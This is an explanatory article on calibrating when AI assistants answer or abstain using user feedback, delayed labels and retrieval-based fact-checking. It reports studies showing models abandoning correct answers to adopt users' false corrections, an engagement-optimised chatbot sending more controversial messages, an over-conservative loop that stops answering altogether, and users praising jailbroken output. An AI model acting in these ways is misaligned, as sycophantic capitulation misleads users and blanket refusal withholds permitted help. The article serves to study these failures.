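A program that offers several candidate answers gets more labels when it is cautious, because it shows larger sets, whereas a cautious assistant that declines to answer gets fewer. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-Bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (Yang, Kim and Park, 2026) studies semi-bandit feedback, where the program receives the right answer only if it was among the candidates shown. For example, an assistant might offer three answers and let the user click the correct one. If the right answer was shown, the program can compute which other thresholds for choosing candidates would also have included it. Otherwise, it can infer only that every smaller set would have missed the right answer too.

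Yang and colleagues tested their method on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, with a target miss rate of 15%. When they changed how candidates were scored over time, the miss rate still approached the target, although the sets were larger than those of a method that always received the right label. An earlier method, whose guarantee requires a stable source of data, became steadily more conservative. The new method's guarantee covers changing data but is very loose. At these settings, one of its terms alone allows a miss rate more than 35 percentage points above the target, and the researchers say the bound may not be tight.

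### ExAUL: learning from answers and refusals

ExAUL, the method by Lee and colleagues, draws a threshold at random for each question, favouring those with high weights. It treats the choice of threshold as a bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines, or "arms", and sees only the payoff of the one he plays. He wants to do nearly as well as if he had played the best machine throughout. In ExAUL the arms are thresholds, by default 1,000 spaced evenly from 0 to 1.

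After each question, the software assigns a loss to the outcome. The paper's formula reduces to three values. In these, λ sets how heavily errors count compared with refusals, and T is now the number of questions, answered or not.

| Outcome | Loss | Loss for α = 0.10, T = 15,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | λ/(1 + λ) | 0.992 |
| Refusal | (1 + λα)/(1 + λ) | 0.107 |

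Lee and colleagues set λ to √T, about 122 here. Answering then has a lower expected loss than refusing when the chance of a wrong answer is below α + 1/λ, or 10.8%, which is slightly above the target.

The next step, called feedback unlocking, applies a rating of an answer given at 0.8 confidence to every threshold up to 0.8. If the software instead draws a threshold of 0.9 for the same question, the assistant declines, as it would at any threshold above 0.8. All of these thresholds get the refusal loss of 0.107, which requires no reaction from the user. The refusal gives no information about thresholds of 0.8 and below.

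ExAUL uses inverse-probability weighting to compensate for missing feedback. It divides each loss by the total probability of the thresholds that would have led to the same action, plus a small constant that keeps the division stable. Suppose only thresholds up to 0.8 would let the assistant answer a question, and their combined probability is 0.25. The assistant then answers a quarter of the time, so the loss from a wrong answer is multiplied by about four, and the weights of those thresholds fall by about 8%. A refusal lowers the weights of the stricter thresholds by about 0.3%. Unlike the operator in the silence example, ExAUL has the exact probabilities, because the software makes the random draw.

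This also lets an over-cautious assistant eventually start answering again. Each refusal lowers the weight of only the thresholds strict enough to have caused it, so a long run of refusals shifts probability towards lower thresholds.

### From regret to an error rate

Theorems about bandits limit regret, R, which is the total loss of the thresholds drawn minus the total loss of the best single threshold in hindsight. An operator wants a limit on the error rate, and a short calculation connects the two. Suppose the assistant answers N of T questions and gets W of them wrong. Multiply all losses by 1 + λ to clear the fractions, and compare the assistant with a threshold of 1, which declines everything because confidence in this set-up is always below 1. The best threshold does at least as well as that one, so the assistant's loss can exceed it by at most the regret:

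λW + (T − N)(1 + λα) ≤ T(1 + λα) + (1 + λ)R

Cancel the common terms and divide by λN:

W/N − α ≤ 1/λ + (1 + 1/λ) × R/N

The left-hand side is the excess error rate among the answers given. Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, R grows no faster than √T. So if λ = √T and the assistant keeps answering a steady share of questions, both terms on the right shrink as 1/√T. The proof holds for questions of any difficulty and in any order, even if an opponent chooses them in response to earlier answers.

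The guarantee is weak for short runs. With 15,000 questions, 1,000 thresholds and 95% certainty, the theorem limits the error rate to about 11 percentage points above the target if the assistant answers everything, and about 20 points if it answers half. After a million questions, the limit is 1.3 points above the target if the assistant answers everything.

### What ExAUL did in tests

Measured results were much better than the theorem guarantees. In a simulated dialogue, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered questions about text passages, while a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, played a user who moved on to a new passage after at most ten turns. After 15,000 questions, the error rate with ExAUL had fallen to about 11%, against a target of 10%. The same model without abstention had an error rate of about 19%. The theorem's upper limit on the error rate for a run of this length is at least 20%, so it does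 not guarantee any improvement over never abstaining.

In another test, a model playing the user used the assistant's decisions to pick questions that would make it fail. At first the model asked only hard questions, and the assistant declined most of them. The model then mixed hard questions that GPT-5.4 answered overconfidently with easy ones that it answered underconfidently, but the error rate stayed below the 20% target. When the researchers replaced the confidence score with random noise half the time, the error rate still moved towards the target, but more slowly, and the assistant declined more often.

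When a stream mixes easier and harder questions, an operator could see ExAUL meet its overall error target while users asking the harder questions face about twice that rate. Lee and colleagues combined TriviaQA with Natural Questions, a harder set of questions that people had typed into a search engine, and ran 60,000 questions with a 10% error target. When Natural Questions supplied a steady 40% of the stream, GPT-5.4's overall error rate was 8.7%, which meets the target. When it supplied 80%, the rate was 13.8%. Across all the mixtures, and for both GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.1 8B, error rates stayed at about 16–21% on Natural Questions and 5–7% on TriviaQA. ExAUL uses one set of weights for all questions, and its guarantee covers only the stream as a whole.

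All of the feedback came from models. In the question-answering tests, GPT-5.4-nano compared each answer with a reference answer, and it agreed with human annotators on 91.7% of about 4,300 responses. Disagreement on 8% of labels is large relative to a 10% target, and the reported error rates depend on the same kind of label. More importantly for real use, every answer in these experiments got a rating. ExAUL corrects for labels lost through its own refusals, because the probability of each refusal is known. It has no correction for users who read an answer and say nothing, so its operator would have to decide how to treat silence, as in the opening example.

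### Late labels

Even accurate labels can arrive too late to prevent errors. Suppose labels arrive 500 answers late and a faulty update raises the error rate from 10% to 30%. About 150 of the next 500 answers will be wrong instead of 50, so users will get about 100 extra wrong answers before the system receives its first label for an answer given after the update.

Then the simple loop overreacts. With a step size of 0.01, the labels on those 500 answers raise τ by an average of 0.002 each, or 1.0 in total. They keep raising it even if a rise of 0.1 has already solved the problem, because the answers were given under the old threshold. If τ started at 0.7, it passes 1 after about 150 of these labels, and the assistant stops answering. The remaining labels push τ higher, and no new ones follow because there are no new answers to label. A step size of 0.001 would limit the total rise to 0.1,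 but the loop would need ten times as many labels to reach the same long-run accuracy.

Wang and Simeone (2026), in *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control*, give a bound for loops that output sets of candidates and apply each label to the current threshold when it arrives. If no label is more than d rounds late, the long-run error rate differs from the target by at most

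B/(ηT) + (d + 1)/T

where B is the largest possible score, as before. The delays can otherwise follow any pattern, and so can the data. With B = 1, η = 0.01 and a delay of up to 500 rounds, the bound is 6 percentage points after 10,000 rounds and 0.6 after 100,000. Without delay it would be about 1 point and 0.1. Like the earlier guarantees for sets, this one doesn't cover an assistant that only answers or declines, as the shutdown in the example shows.

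How the software applies a late label can matter more than the delay. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) analyses a loop with a fixed delay in which each update starts from the setting used for the prediction being labelled. With a delay of 500 rounds, this amounts to 500 separate loops, each updated with every 500th outcome. For an initial setting of 10% and a step size of 0.01, the paper's bound falls to one percentage point after about 4.5 million rounds. If each update starts from the current setting instead, the bound falls to that level after about 60,000 rounds. Both bounds are worst-case, so either loop may do better in practice.

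El Halabi and Brandt derive another bound for how the loop performs at a typical moment, which these long-run bounds don't describe. It requires the process to be stable over time, and it grows with how far the ideal setting moves during the delay. Under this bound, even a short delay can do serious harm if conditions change quickly, but a long one does little if they change slowly.

In simulations with delays of up to 40 steps, delay made no difference when forecast errors were independent, because old errors carried no information about new ones. When each error resembled the one before, performance depended mainly on the delay divided by the memory length, which is the number of steps it takes for the correlation between errors to fall to 37%. Plotting results against this ratio instead of the raw delay reduced the scatter between settings by about 79%. As the delay approached the memory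 length, most of the benefit of adapting disappeared and the best step size fell sharply. The ratio explained less when only the size of the errors was predictable, and it doesn't apply to sudden shifts, which have no memory length. After those shifts, longer delays generally made the temporary failures more severe, but not consistently longer.

If these results carry over to chat, a label that arrives a day late should still be useful for an assistant whose topics drift over months, but much less useful for questions about the day's news.

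### When the operator can't wait for every label

Waiting also takes up resources, because an expert team can hold only so many answers in its queue. Wang and Simeone give human annotation of question answering as an example. In their model, the operator can keep at most K answers waiting for labels at a time. If it drops an answer before the label arrives, the label is lost.

An obvious policy is to keep only the K most recent answers open for labels. In a test with 3,610 questions from Natural Questions and an average simulated delay of 30 questions, this policy dropped nearly every answer before its label arrived when K was 1, 2 or 4. As a result, the threshold hardly moved, and the average loss stayed close to its maximum of 1, well above the target of 0.3. The policy needed a K of 16 to reach the target.

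Wang and Simeone instead choose at random which answers to follow and keep those open for longer. In their version for unpredictable delays, the software selects each answer with a fixed probability p and, if there is room, follows it until its label arrives or the maximum delay has passed. It divides each update by p so that the label also represents answers the software didn't follow. If p is too high, the queue fills up and the software loses labels, which dividing by p doesn't correct. If p is too low, each label gets so much weight that the threshold becomes erratic.

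A few places give most of the benefit of following everything. With K places, the bound is (d/T)^(K/(K+1)), apart from the start-up term and a constant factor, where d is again the maximum delay. With a delay of up to 100 rounds and T = 10,000, that term is 0.10 with one place and 0.025 with four, compared with 0.01 when the operator can follow everything. The number of places needed to match the unlimited rate grows only logarithmically with T/d. In the question-answering test, the average loss approached the target as the number of places grew.

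If delays are independent and the operator knows their distribution, the software can do better by dropping an answer once its label is unlikely to arrive soon. The average delay then replaces the maximum in the bound. To correct for labels that arrive after the cut-off, the software also divides each label's weight by the share that usually arrive in time. If 80% of labels arrive within a week and the operator waits no longer, each label that arrives in time counts as 1.25 labels. This works only if a label's delay is unrelated to whether the answer was correct. If users report mistakes within minutes but confirm good advice weeks later, the early labels will overstate the error rate.

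Delays in a review queue are probably not independent, because one backlog holds up every answer behind it. Wang and Simeone tested increasingly correlated delays on an image-classification task with four places. The version designed for independent delays kept its loss near the target when the correlation lasted up to about 10 rounds, but its loss approached twice the target as the correlation lasted longer. The version that follows answers with a fixed probability stayed close to the target throughout, but it needed larger candidate sets than a program that could follow every answer.

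## How well do user corrections track errors?

Users mostly react to whether an answer satisfied them, but calibration requires labels that show whether it was true. A user may thank the assistant for a wrong dosage, or complain about a correct tax estimate because it is high. The miss rate b and the false-alarm rate a of user corrections therefore depend on which reactions the operator counts as corrections and whether users could have noticed the errors.

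### What each reaction implies

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) sorts the messages that users send after an answer into praise and four kinds of complaint, following categories that Shachar Don-Yehiya and colleagues proposed in 2024. Chat services can also collect ratings, and their logs show when a user leaves. The table lists what an operator can infer from each signal.

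| Reaction | About satisfaction | About truth |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Whether the user liked the answer as a whole | Little, since the reason may be length or tone |
| Objection without an answer ("that's wrong") | The user is dissatisfied | A direct claim of error, with nothing to check it against |
| Objection with an answer ("no, it was 1987") | The user expected something else | A direct claim of error that someone can check |
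| Rephrased request | The answer missed what the user wanted | Little, since the answer may be true but beside the point |
| Request for clarification | Something was missing or unclear | The answer may be incomplete without being false |
| Thanks or praise | The user is content | The user probably believed the answer |
| Leaving | Unclear, since the user may have finished or given up | Nothing by itself |

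Objections that include the user's own answer are the best source of labels, because the operator can have someone compare that answer with the assistant's. Rephrased requests and requests for clarification are the riskiest to count as errors, because they often follow an answer that was accurate but unhelpful, such as a correct chart with no label on one axis. If 5% of correct answers draw such a request and the calibration loop counts each one as an error, those requests alone would use up nearly half of a 10% error target.

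Even an explicit complaint may apply only to the user who makes it. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected complaints from real conversations and had a language model judge whether each one would apply to everyone who asked the same question. The model judged that 47.9% would, and a human reviewer agreed with 86.1% of a sample of 165 verdicts. In one example of a complaint that would not, a user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The first recipe contained no mistake, so a loop that raised its threshold in response would be adjusting to the user's diet rather than to an error. The 47.9% is not an error rate, because a complaint that applies to everyone may be about layout.

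### How often users react

Liu and colleagues labelled every user turn after the first in 109 conversations to measure how common such reactions are. They took 75 from LMSYS, a collection in which people mostly compare anonymous models, and 34 from WildChat, whose users got free access to GPT models in return for sharing their logs. They later dropped one LMSYS conversation because of a faulty label. The table gives the share of turns that contained any feedback.

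| User turn | LMSYS | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Second | 43 of 74 (58%) | 30 of 34 (88%) |
| Third | 26 of 32 (81%) | 24 of 30 (80%) |
| Fourth | 13 of 17 (76%) | 26 of 29 (90%) |
| Fifth or later | 24 of 25 (96%) | 85 of 86 (99%) |

Most of this feedback was negative, and praise was rare. These rates are much higher than the share of all answers that draw a reaction, because they exclude everyone who stopped after the first answer. The LMSYS conversations also came from an earlier collection of feedback examples, which probably raises the figures further. A rate of 99% doesn't mean that 99% of the preceding answers were wrong, because requests for more detail count as negative feedback and people still talking to an assistant at the fifth turn usually want it to change something.

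Human readers can recognise these reactions fairly consistently. Two of the researchers separately labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.70 on whether a turn contained feedback and 0.60 on the exact type of feedback.

An operator with millions of conversations would need software to do this reading. Liu and colleagues tried GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, with a prompt that included worked examples. On the fully labelled conversations, 61.1% of the turns it flagged contained feedback (its precision), and it found 35.9% of all feedback turns (its recall). For every 100 feedback turns, it would miss about 64 and raise about 23 false alerts. Feedback was so common that flagging turns at random would have been about as precise. The same prompt reached a recall of 69.2% on short excerpts that always ended in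 feedback, so the difficulty lay mostly in picking feedback out of a long conversation.

A missed reaction affects the loop in the same way as a user's silence. In the earlier example, users objected to 30% of wrong answers. If the software recognises 36% of those objections, only about 11% of wrong answers get an error label. An operator who counts silence as approval then misses 89% of wrong answers, and the true error rate could rise above 90% before the loop raised the threshold. A current model would probably detect more objections than GPT-4o mini did, but it would still miss the 70% of errors to which nobody objected.

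Praise also doesn't always mean that an answer was good. Liu and colleagues compared the requests that led to praise with a random sample and found them slightly more toxic in both LMSYS and WildChat. In the examples they read, some users praised the model for not refusing an inappropriate request. Many of the praised LMSYS conversations involved jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety rules, and users praised the model to encourage it to continue. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were on average the best written, so praise there may more often reflect a good answer to a clear question. Operators therefore can't assume that praise means the same thing on different services.

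### Attempts to learn from reactions

Liu and colleagues also tested whether complaints help to train a better model. They gathered 20,000 exchanges in which a user had complained, then used GPT-4o mini to write new answers, either from the original question alone or from the question and the complaint. They trained two small open models on these answers. With WildChat data, answers written using the complaint raised the score of one model, Vicuna 7B, from 6.09 to 6.86 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short two-part questions. Answers written from the question alone raised it to 6.38. On WildBench, which has longer and harder requests, answers written using the complaint lowered the model's score from 26.0 to 23.4, while answers written from the question alone raised it to 28.0. New answers to randomly chosen questions did at least as well, at 28.7, so knowing which questions had drawn complaints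 brought no gain on the harder test.

These results are weaker evidence about labels than they may seem, because a complaint that is useless for training can still mark a real error. Training requires information about what a better answer looks like, while calibration requires only knowing whether the original answer was right.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues dispute even the conclusion about training. They planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition, and asked models to improve the answers with and without simulated feedback. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, repaired 42.7% of the errors without feedback and 77.9% with it. On complaints from real conversations, feedback raised the repair rate from 26% to 53% for Qwen3 8B and from 70% to 89% for the larger Gemini 3 Flash. In the real cases where only the revision made with feedback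 fixed the problem, a second model acting as judge preferred that revision just 34% of the time for Gemini 3 Flash and 54% for Qwen3 8B. Earlier studies that relied on such judges may therefore have underestimated the benefit of feedback.

The experiment shows that models can act on what users tell them, but not how often users are right. The simulated feedback was correct by design. In the real conversations, a revision counted as a success if it addressed the user's complaint, so a model that inserted a user's mistake would have passed. Human annotators also agreed only weakly with the automatic verdicts on the real data (kappa = 0.24).

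The clearest success with such signals came from a setting where users knew the answer. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024) had people play a game with a small vision-language model. Both players saw the same ten abstract shapes, and the human had to describe three to five of them until the model had selected exactly those. After each round of games, the researchers used the original model to classify the human's messages as approval or disapproval, then trained the player on the approved moves. Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. When the researchers brought back the untrained player at the end, it won only 33%, so the gain did not come simply from humans learning to give better instructions.

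This worked because the human had the list of targets and saw every selection. An objection almost always meant a selection was wrong, and it usually came on the next turn. More than 90% of the messages the software read as approval were actually positive or neutral. A person who asks an assistant when a treaty was signed has no such list to check the answer against. Chen and colleagues warn that signals in conversational question answering may be more complex and further from the answer they concern. Even in the game, also training on the moves that had drawn disapproval made the results worse, because rejecting one move leaves many others possible.

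A signal can have little to do with truth when there are no targets, as an older experiment shows. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) used 3.1 million user messages sent to BlenderBot, Meta's chatbot for casual conversation. They trained software to predict how a user would respond to each candidate reply, and had the chatbot choose the reply with the best prediction. When it chose replies likely to draw at least 20 words from the user, human judges preferred it to the original by 12 percentage points. Choosing replies likely to keep the user from leaving brought no improvement and raised the share of controversial messages from 17% to 24.5%, perhaps because people tend to answer provocative messages. Choosing replies likely to produce joy halved that share. Pang and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and nothing in these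 signals would have made the chatbot more truthful.

### Do users notice factual errors?

Users can't correct errors they don't notice, so user corrections miss at least that share of errors. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication of how high that share can be. In a pilot with 21 people, each participant evaluated three answers to everyday requests such as choosing earbuds or planning a trip. One answer was correct, one broke a requirement in the instructions, and one contradicted the source documents supplied with it. Six participants identified the broken requirement, and one identified the factual error.

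With so few people, the true rate at which users catch factual errors could be as high as about 24%. But if users caught one factual error in 21 and never objected to a correct answer, b would be 95%. The reported error rate would then stay below a 10% target even if every answer were wrong. Zheng and colleagues dropped factual errors from their main experiment because so few people found them.

Of the 180 people in the main experiment, 143 reported that they always or often compared options and checked details when using AI. The experiment may still understate how carefully users check, because participants weren't going to live in the apartment or wear the earbuds. People spending their own money have more reason to check.

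Real conversations also contain errors that users overlook. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) examined 50 of them and found only 12 answers with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. Most of the false statements were plausible, such as a figure that was slightly off or an invented book by a real author. Twice, the user chose the option with the most errors. Another user, an expert on Italian comics, kept questioning the model until it made something up. The sample is tiny, but it shows why the value of a thumbs-up as a label can depend heavily on who gives it.

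In interviews for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people likewise said they could usually spot ChatGPT's mistakes in subjects they already knew. One participant sometimes judged by whether a sentence sounded odd, which would catch few errors when a model writes fluently. These are self-assessments, and people can't report the errors they missed. Trust matters too. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) tested people on questions after showing them a chatbot's answers. Those who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong.

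An operator who knew users' areas of expertise could give more weight to their objections in those areas. Expertise also creates a selection problem, because users tend to be least able to judge the answers for which labels would be most useful.

OpenAI uses user reports in a way that depends less on each report being right. *Introducing GPT-5.4*, its 2026 announcement of that model, describes a test on anonymised prompts where users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI claims that on these prompts, GPT-5.4's individual statements were 33% less likely to be false than GPT-5.2's, and its full answers were 18% less likely to contain any error. Peters's *OpenAI says GPT-5.5 Instant reduces ChatGPT hallucinations by over 50%* reports a similar claim for a later model, with 37.3% fewer inaccurate statements in flagged conversations.

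Here users' flags select the questions, and a false flag does little harm if someone then checks the new answers independently. The two percentages for GPT-5.4 differ because one counts false statements and the other counts answers containing any error. If an answer made ten independent statements and 15% of them were false, about 80% of answers would contain an error. Cutting false statements by a third would lower that to about 65%, a relative reduction of only 19%. Neither percentage measures the error rate in ordinary use, because the prompts come from the minority of conversations where someone noticed a problem. If the flagged answers came from GPT-5.2, the comparison would also favour any newer model, since the prompts would have been selected for GPT-5.2's failures.

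### How stated confidence affects objections

Users have less reason to question an answer delivered with confidence. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured this with a puzzle. A human described which piece to place, and an AI model chose one from 24 similar pieces and reported what it had done. Then 210 people watched recordings of these exchanges, took the human's role and decided whether to accept each move.

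When people saw only the model's usual message and not the board, they accepted 78% of the wrong moves. Their estimates of whether a move was right were no better than chance. If their acceptance was also unrelated to whether the move was right, they rejected 22% of the right moves too. The two rates then add up to 1 (a + b = 1), and no statistical adjustment can recover the true error rate from such labels.

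Other participants saw messages that described the chosen piece precisely and expressed doubt when the move was wrong. They accepted 36% of the wrong moves and 74% of the right ones. That is a large improvement, but an operator who counted each rejection as an error would mislabel 26% of the right moves (a = 26%), and would need to aim for a reported error rate of about 30% to get a true rate of 10%.

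The researchers knew which moves were wrong when they placed those doubts, and no assistant has that knowledge. When they instead placed doubts according to the model's own uncertainty, which was only slightly better than chance at picking out errors, the doubts could do more harm than good because people followed them wherever they appeared. Poelitz and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which people were less willing to accept answers that began with "I'm not sure", but their decisions were no more accurate.

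In a calibration loop, b therefore changes with the confidence the assistant displays. Suppose users never object to correct answers, and the two acceptance rates from the puzzle apply to wrong ones. Of 100 answers given at 0.9 confidence without a hedge, 20 are wrong and users object to about four. Of 100 answers given at 0.6 with a hedge, 40 are wrong and users object to about 26. Users thus miss a larger share of the errors in the confident answers, where overconfidence does the most damage. The hedged answers appear to be 74% correct instead of 60%, and the confident ones 96% instead of 80%. A developer who recalibrated on these labels would raise the confidence of the unhedged answers, which is already too high.

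Features of a conversation other than expressed confidence have a similar effect. In their main experiment, Zheng and colleagues had the assistant ask half of the participants two questions about their preferences before answering. These participants felt better understood and were more satisfied, but they spent less time checking the answer and more often accepted it unchanged, even when it broke a stated requirement. They were most likely to overlook a breach in the part of the task that the assistant had asked about. Consistency can also reassure people. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) cites research in which people were largely sensitive to whether a model's responses were consistent, and less so to whether they were correct. Users may therefore object less often to a model that repeats the same mistake than to one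 whose answers vary.

### What a correction does to the conversation

A correction is also an instruction to the model, which may adopt it whether or not it is true. Users who object usually say that the model is wrong and offer another answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) separated the two. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, on 200 trivia questions. The model had answered 119 correctly and 81 incorrectly before the user's second message.

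| User's second message | Wrong answers put right | Right answers lost | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 | 56.5% |
| Objects, offers no answer | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| Objects, offers the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States the right answer only | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Objects, offers a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |
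| States a wrong answer only | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |

Most of the 15 right answers lost after a true correction are scoring artefacts, where the first answer was an acceptable variant of the correct one. The rest of the table shows that the model usually followed the answer the user supplied, whether it was right or wrong. It adopted a plainly stated right answer in 70% of the cases where it had been wrong, and switched to a plainly stated wrong answer in 65% of the cases where it had been right. Objections that offered no answer mostly made its answers worse.

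Even infrequent false corrections can cancel most of the benefit of true ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers are wrong. If users state the right answer in 30 of those cases, the model fixes about 21. If users also state a wrong answer in 27 of the 900 cases where the model was correct, a false-alarm rate of 3%, the model switches to a wrong answer in about 17. Users were right in 30 of their 57 corrections, but the net gain is only about 4 correct answers per 1,000.

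Other models followed the same pattern but differed in how easily they gave up a correct answer. On the same set of questions, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, adopted 50 true corrections and gave up only eight right answers when a user objected and offered a false one. Tran did not test large commercial assistants or answers longer than a short phrase, so the rates for current products could be much better. The labels are still at risk as long as a model sometimes accepts false corrections. After a false correction, the log may show an objection, an apology, a new answer and a "thank you", just as it might after a true one, and software that counts the thanks would label the wrong answer as right.

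An operator can avoid part of this by attaching the user's objection to the original answer and to the confidence recorded before the objection. Confidence measured after the objection depends heavily on the method. Tran compared four methods on the same conversations, before and after a user objected and proposed a wrong answer. The first uses the number the model states, and the second uses the likelihood of the words in its answer. The third is a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal state after its first answers. The fourth uses the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its own answer is true. The ranking score is the chance that a correct answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

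| Confidence method | ECE before | ECE after | Ranking before | Ranking after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Likelihood of the words | 0.23 | 0.41 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| Verdict on its own answer | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

After the objection, the share of correct answers fell from 59% to 44%. Calibration appeared to improve when measured by stated confidence and to get much worse when measured by likelihood, but neither result describes the change in accuracy. Stated confidence was also far too low throughout, averaging 0.28 before the objection and 0.10 after it.

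The model's rating of its own answer worked best of the four methods. Where the model had swapped a right answer for the user's wrong one, the probability it gave to "true" fell by 0.85 on average, so it was repeating an answer it rated as almost certainly false. Where it had accepted a true correction, the probability rose by 0.15. An operator might use a sharp fall to flag corrections that the model should not have accepted. These results come from one model and one set of questions, though, and Tran found that the exact pattern across the four methods did not hold for other models.

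Rephrasing a question gives the operator limited evidence about whether the answer is correct. Tran kept asking Qwen2.5 7B the 81 questions it had answered wrong twice. By the fifth turn the model had corrected two of them, and starting a fresh chat corrected none. When Tran gave it the option to abstain, it abstained on 94% of these questions, but also on 62% of those it had been answering correctly. If a user asks again, gets the same answer and gives up, the log contains a repeated answer and no further objection, which an operator could easily mistake for confirmation.

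### Where users are the best source

User reactions are most reliable when the user already knows the truth or can see the outcome. Preferences are the clearest case, because only the user can say whether a summary was too long for them or a recipe didn't suit their household. But these reactions don't show whether the answer was false. An operator who wants to learn from them needs to count unsuitable answers separately and set a separate target for them, so that preferences don't shift the threshold meant to control factual errors.

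People also know many facts that a general assistant doesn't, such as which entrance of their office is locked at weekends or what their manager agreed to on Monday. An objection that includes an answer is valuable in these cases, since there may be no document to check and no outside expert to ask. The same applies to professional knowledge, as the comics expert showed. Users can also help where another model would be a poor checker. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash compare corrected answers with uncorrected ones. It chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could have fixed the problem unaided, but 72.2% of the time when it would have needed the user's feedback.

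Users can run code and see the result. If an assistant names the wrong library for handling a table of data, the program will probably fail on its first run, and the user will paste the error message into the chat within a minute. That label is specific and hard to get wrong. But code can also run without an error message and do the wrong thing. In one of the errors they planted, Don-Yehiya and colleagues removed the condition that limited a database command to deleting inactive accounts. The command would run normally but delete every user, and no one would object until someone tried to log in.

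## How reliable is automatic checking against retrieved sources?

Retrieval verification tests whether documents support an answer, so it can fail to confirm a true claim that no page supports or confirm a false claim that several pages support. Missing support is common, so a checker's false-alarm rate depends heavily on how the operator treats claims that the search leaves undecided.

### One answer through the pipeline

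*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) used questions about misleading information that circulated on Japanese social media. One question is whether it is free to call an ambulance in Japan. Suppose an assistant replies: "Yes, it's free. Just dial 119. The hospital may still charge you for treatment. It's one of the most reassuring things about living in Japan."

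The program first splits the answer into claims. This answer contains three factual claims and an opinion. Each claim has to make sense by itself, so "Just dial 119" becomes "The number for an ambulance in Japan is 119". FActScore, a method from 2023, skipped this rewriting and produced claims such as "His notable film credits include The Game", which are hard to check without knowing who "he" is. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, added one step to rewrite vague references and another to discard irrelevant claims, then searched Google for evidence.

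*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE still extracted claims that were pointless to check, such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". SAFE also divided one description of a museum into four overlapping claims, and its relevance step threw out some claims that a search could have settled. If SAFE extracts an opinion as a claim, the search will find no support for it, which can cause a false alarm. If SAFE discards a false factual claim, it misses the error. Overlapping claims make one mistake count several times.

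Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. One answer stated that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A program could confirm the victory and the reputation without checking whether the victory strengthened the reputation.

Song and colleagues' VeriScore extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove or disprove. It reads each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after so it can replace pronouns. Three annotators compared its claims with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in 26 of 360 judgments. VeriScore found about 2.3 claims per sentence in GPT-4's continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 per sentence in GPT-4's stories.

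The program then searches for evidence. VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and keeps the titles and snippets of up to ten Google results. Other systems have a model write a keyword query. A poor query more often finds nothing useful, leaving the claim undecided, than turns up evidence against a true claim. Results become less useful further down the list. Annotators found the first result informative for 35.6% of claims and the last for 13.3%. A query that repeats a false claim word for word may tend to return pages that make the same mistake.

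Next, a model compares the claim with what the search found. In VeriScore's scheme, a claim is supported if the evidence backs every part of it and contradicted if some of the evidence conflicts with any part. It is undecided if the evidence doesn't cover some part, or if the results conflict with each other. The model may mistakenly rely on a page about another person with the same name, or overlook the one sentence that supports or contradicts the claim.

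Finally, the program turns the verdicts into a label for the calibration loop. If the loop works with whole answers, a strict rule marks an answer wrong when any of its claims fails, but this increases false alarms. The answers that Niwa and colleagues collected contained 11 claims on average. If a checker wrongly rejects 1% of true claims, independently of one another, it will cause about 10% of fully correct 11-claim answers to be labeled wrong. At 3%, the share is about 28%. The operator could instead label the answer by only the claims that directly address the question, here "it's free", but an answer with a wrong emergency number would then pass.

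### What to do with undecided claims

Even when careful readers check claims against search results, many claims remain undecided. Song and colleagues' annotators judged 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 undecided. In Niwa and colleagues' data, excluding opinions and other claims that can't be true or false, 929 claims were supported, 250 refuted and 559 undecided. The share of wrong claims depends on how the operator counts the undecided ones.

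| Undecided claims | Share wrong, Song and colleagues | Share wrong, Niwa and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as right | 2.8% | 14.4% |
| Left out | 4.9% | 21.2% |
| Counted as wrong | 45.0% | 46.5% |

These are human verdicts, so a better model can't remove this spread by reading more carefully. Missing search results explain little of it. Niwa and colleagues gave three annotators an average of nine pages per claim, and only two of the 1,913 claims had no page. If even one annotator found evidence for or against a claim, that verdict took precedence over "undecided". A wider search would settle some of the claims left undecided, since the researchers accepted only vetted websites and excluded PDF files.

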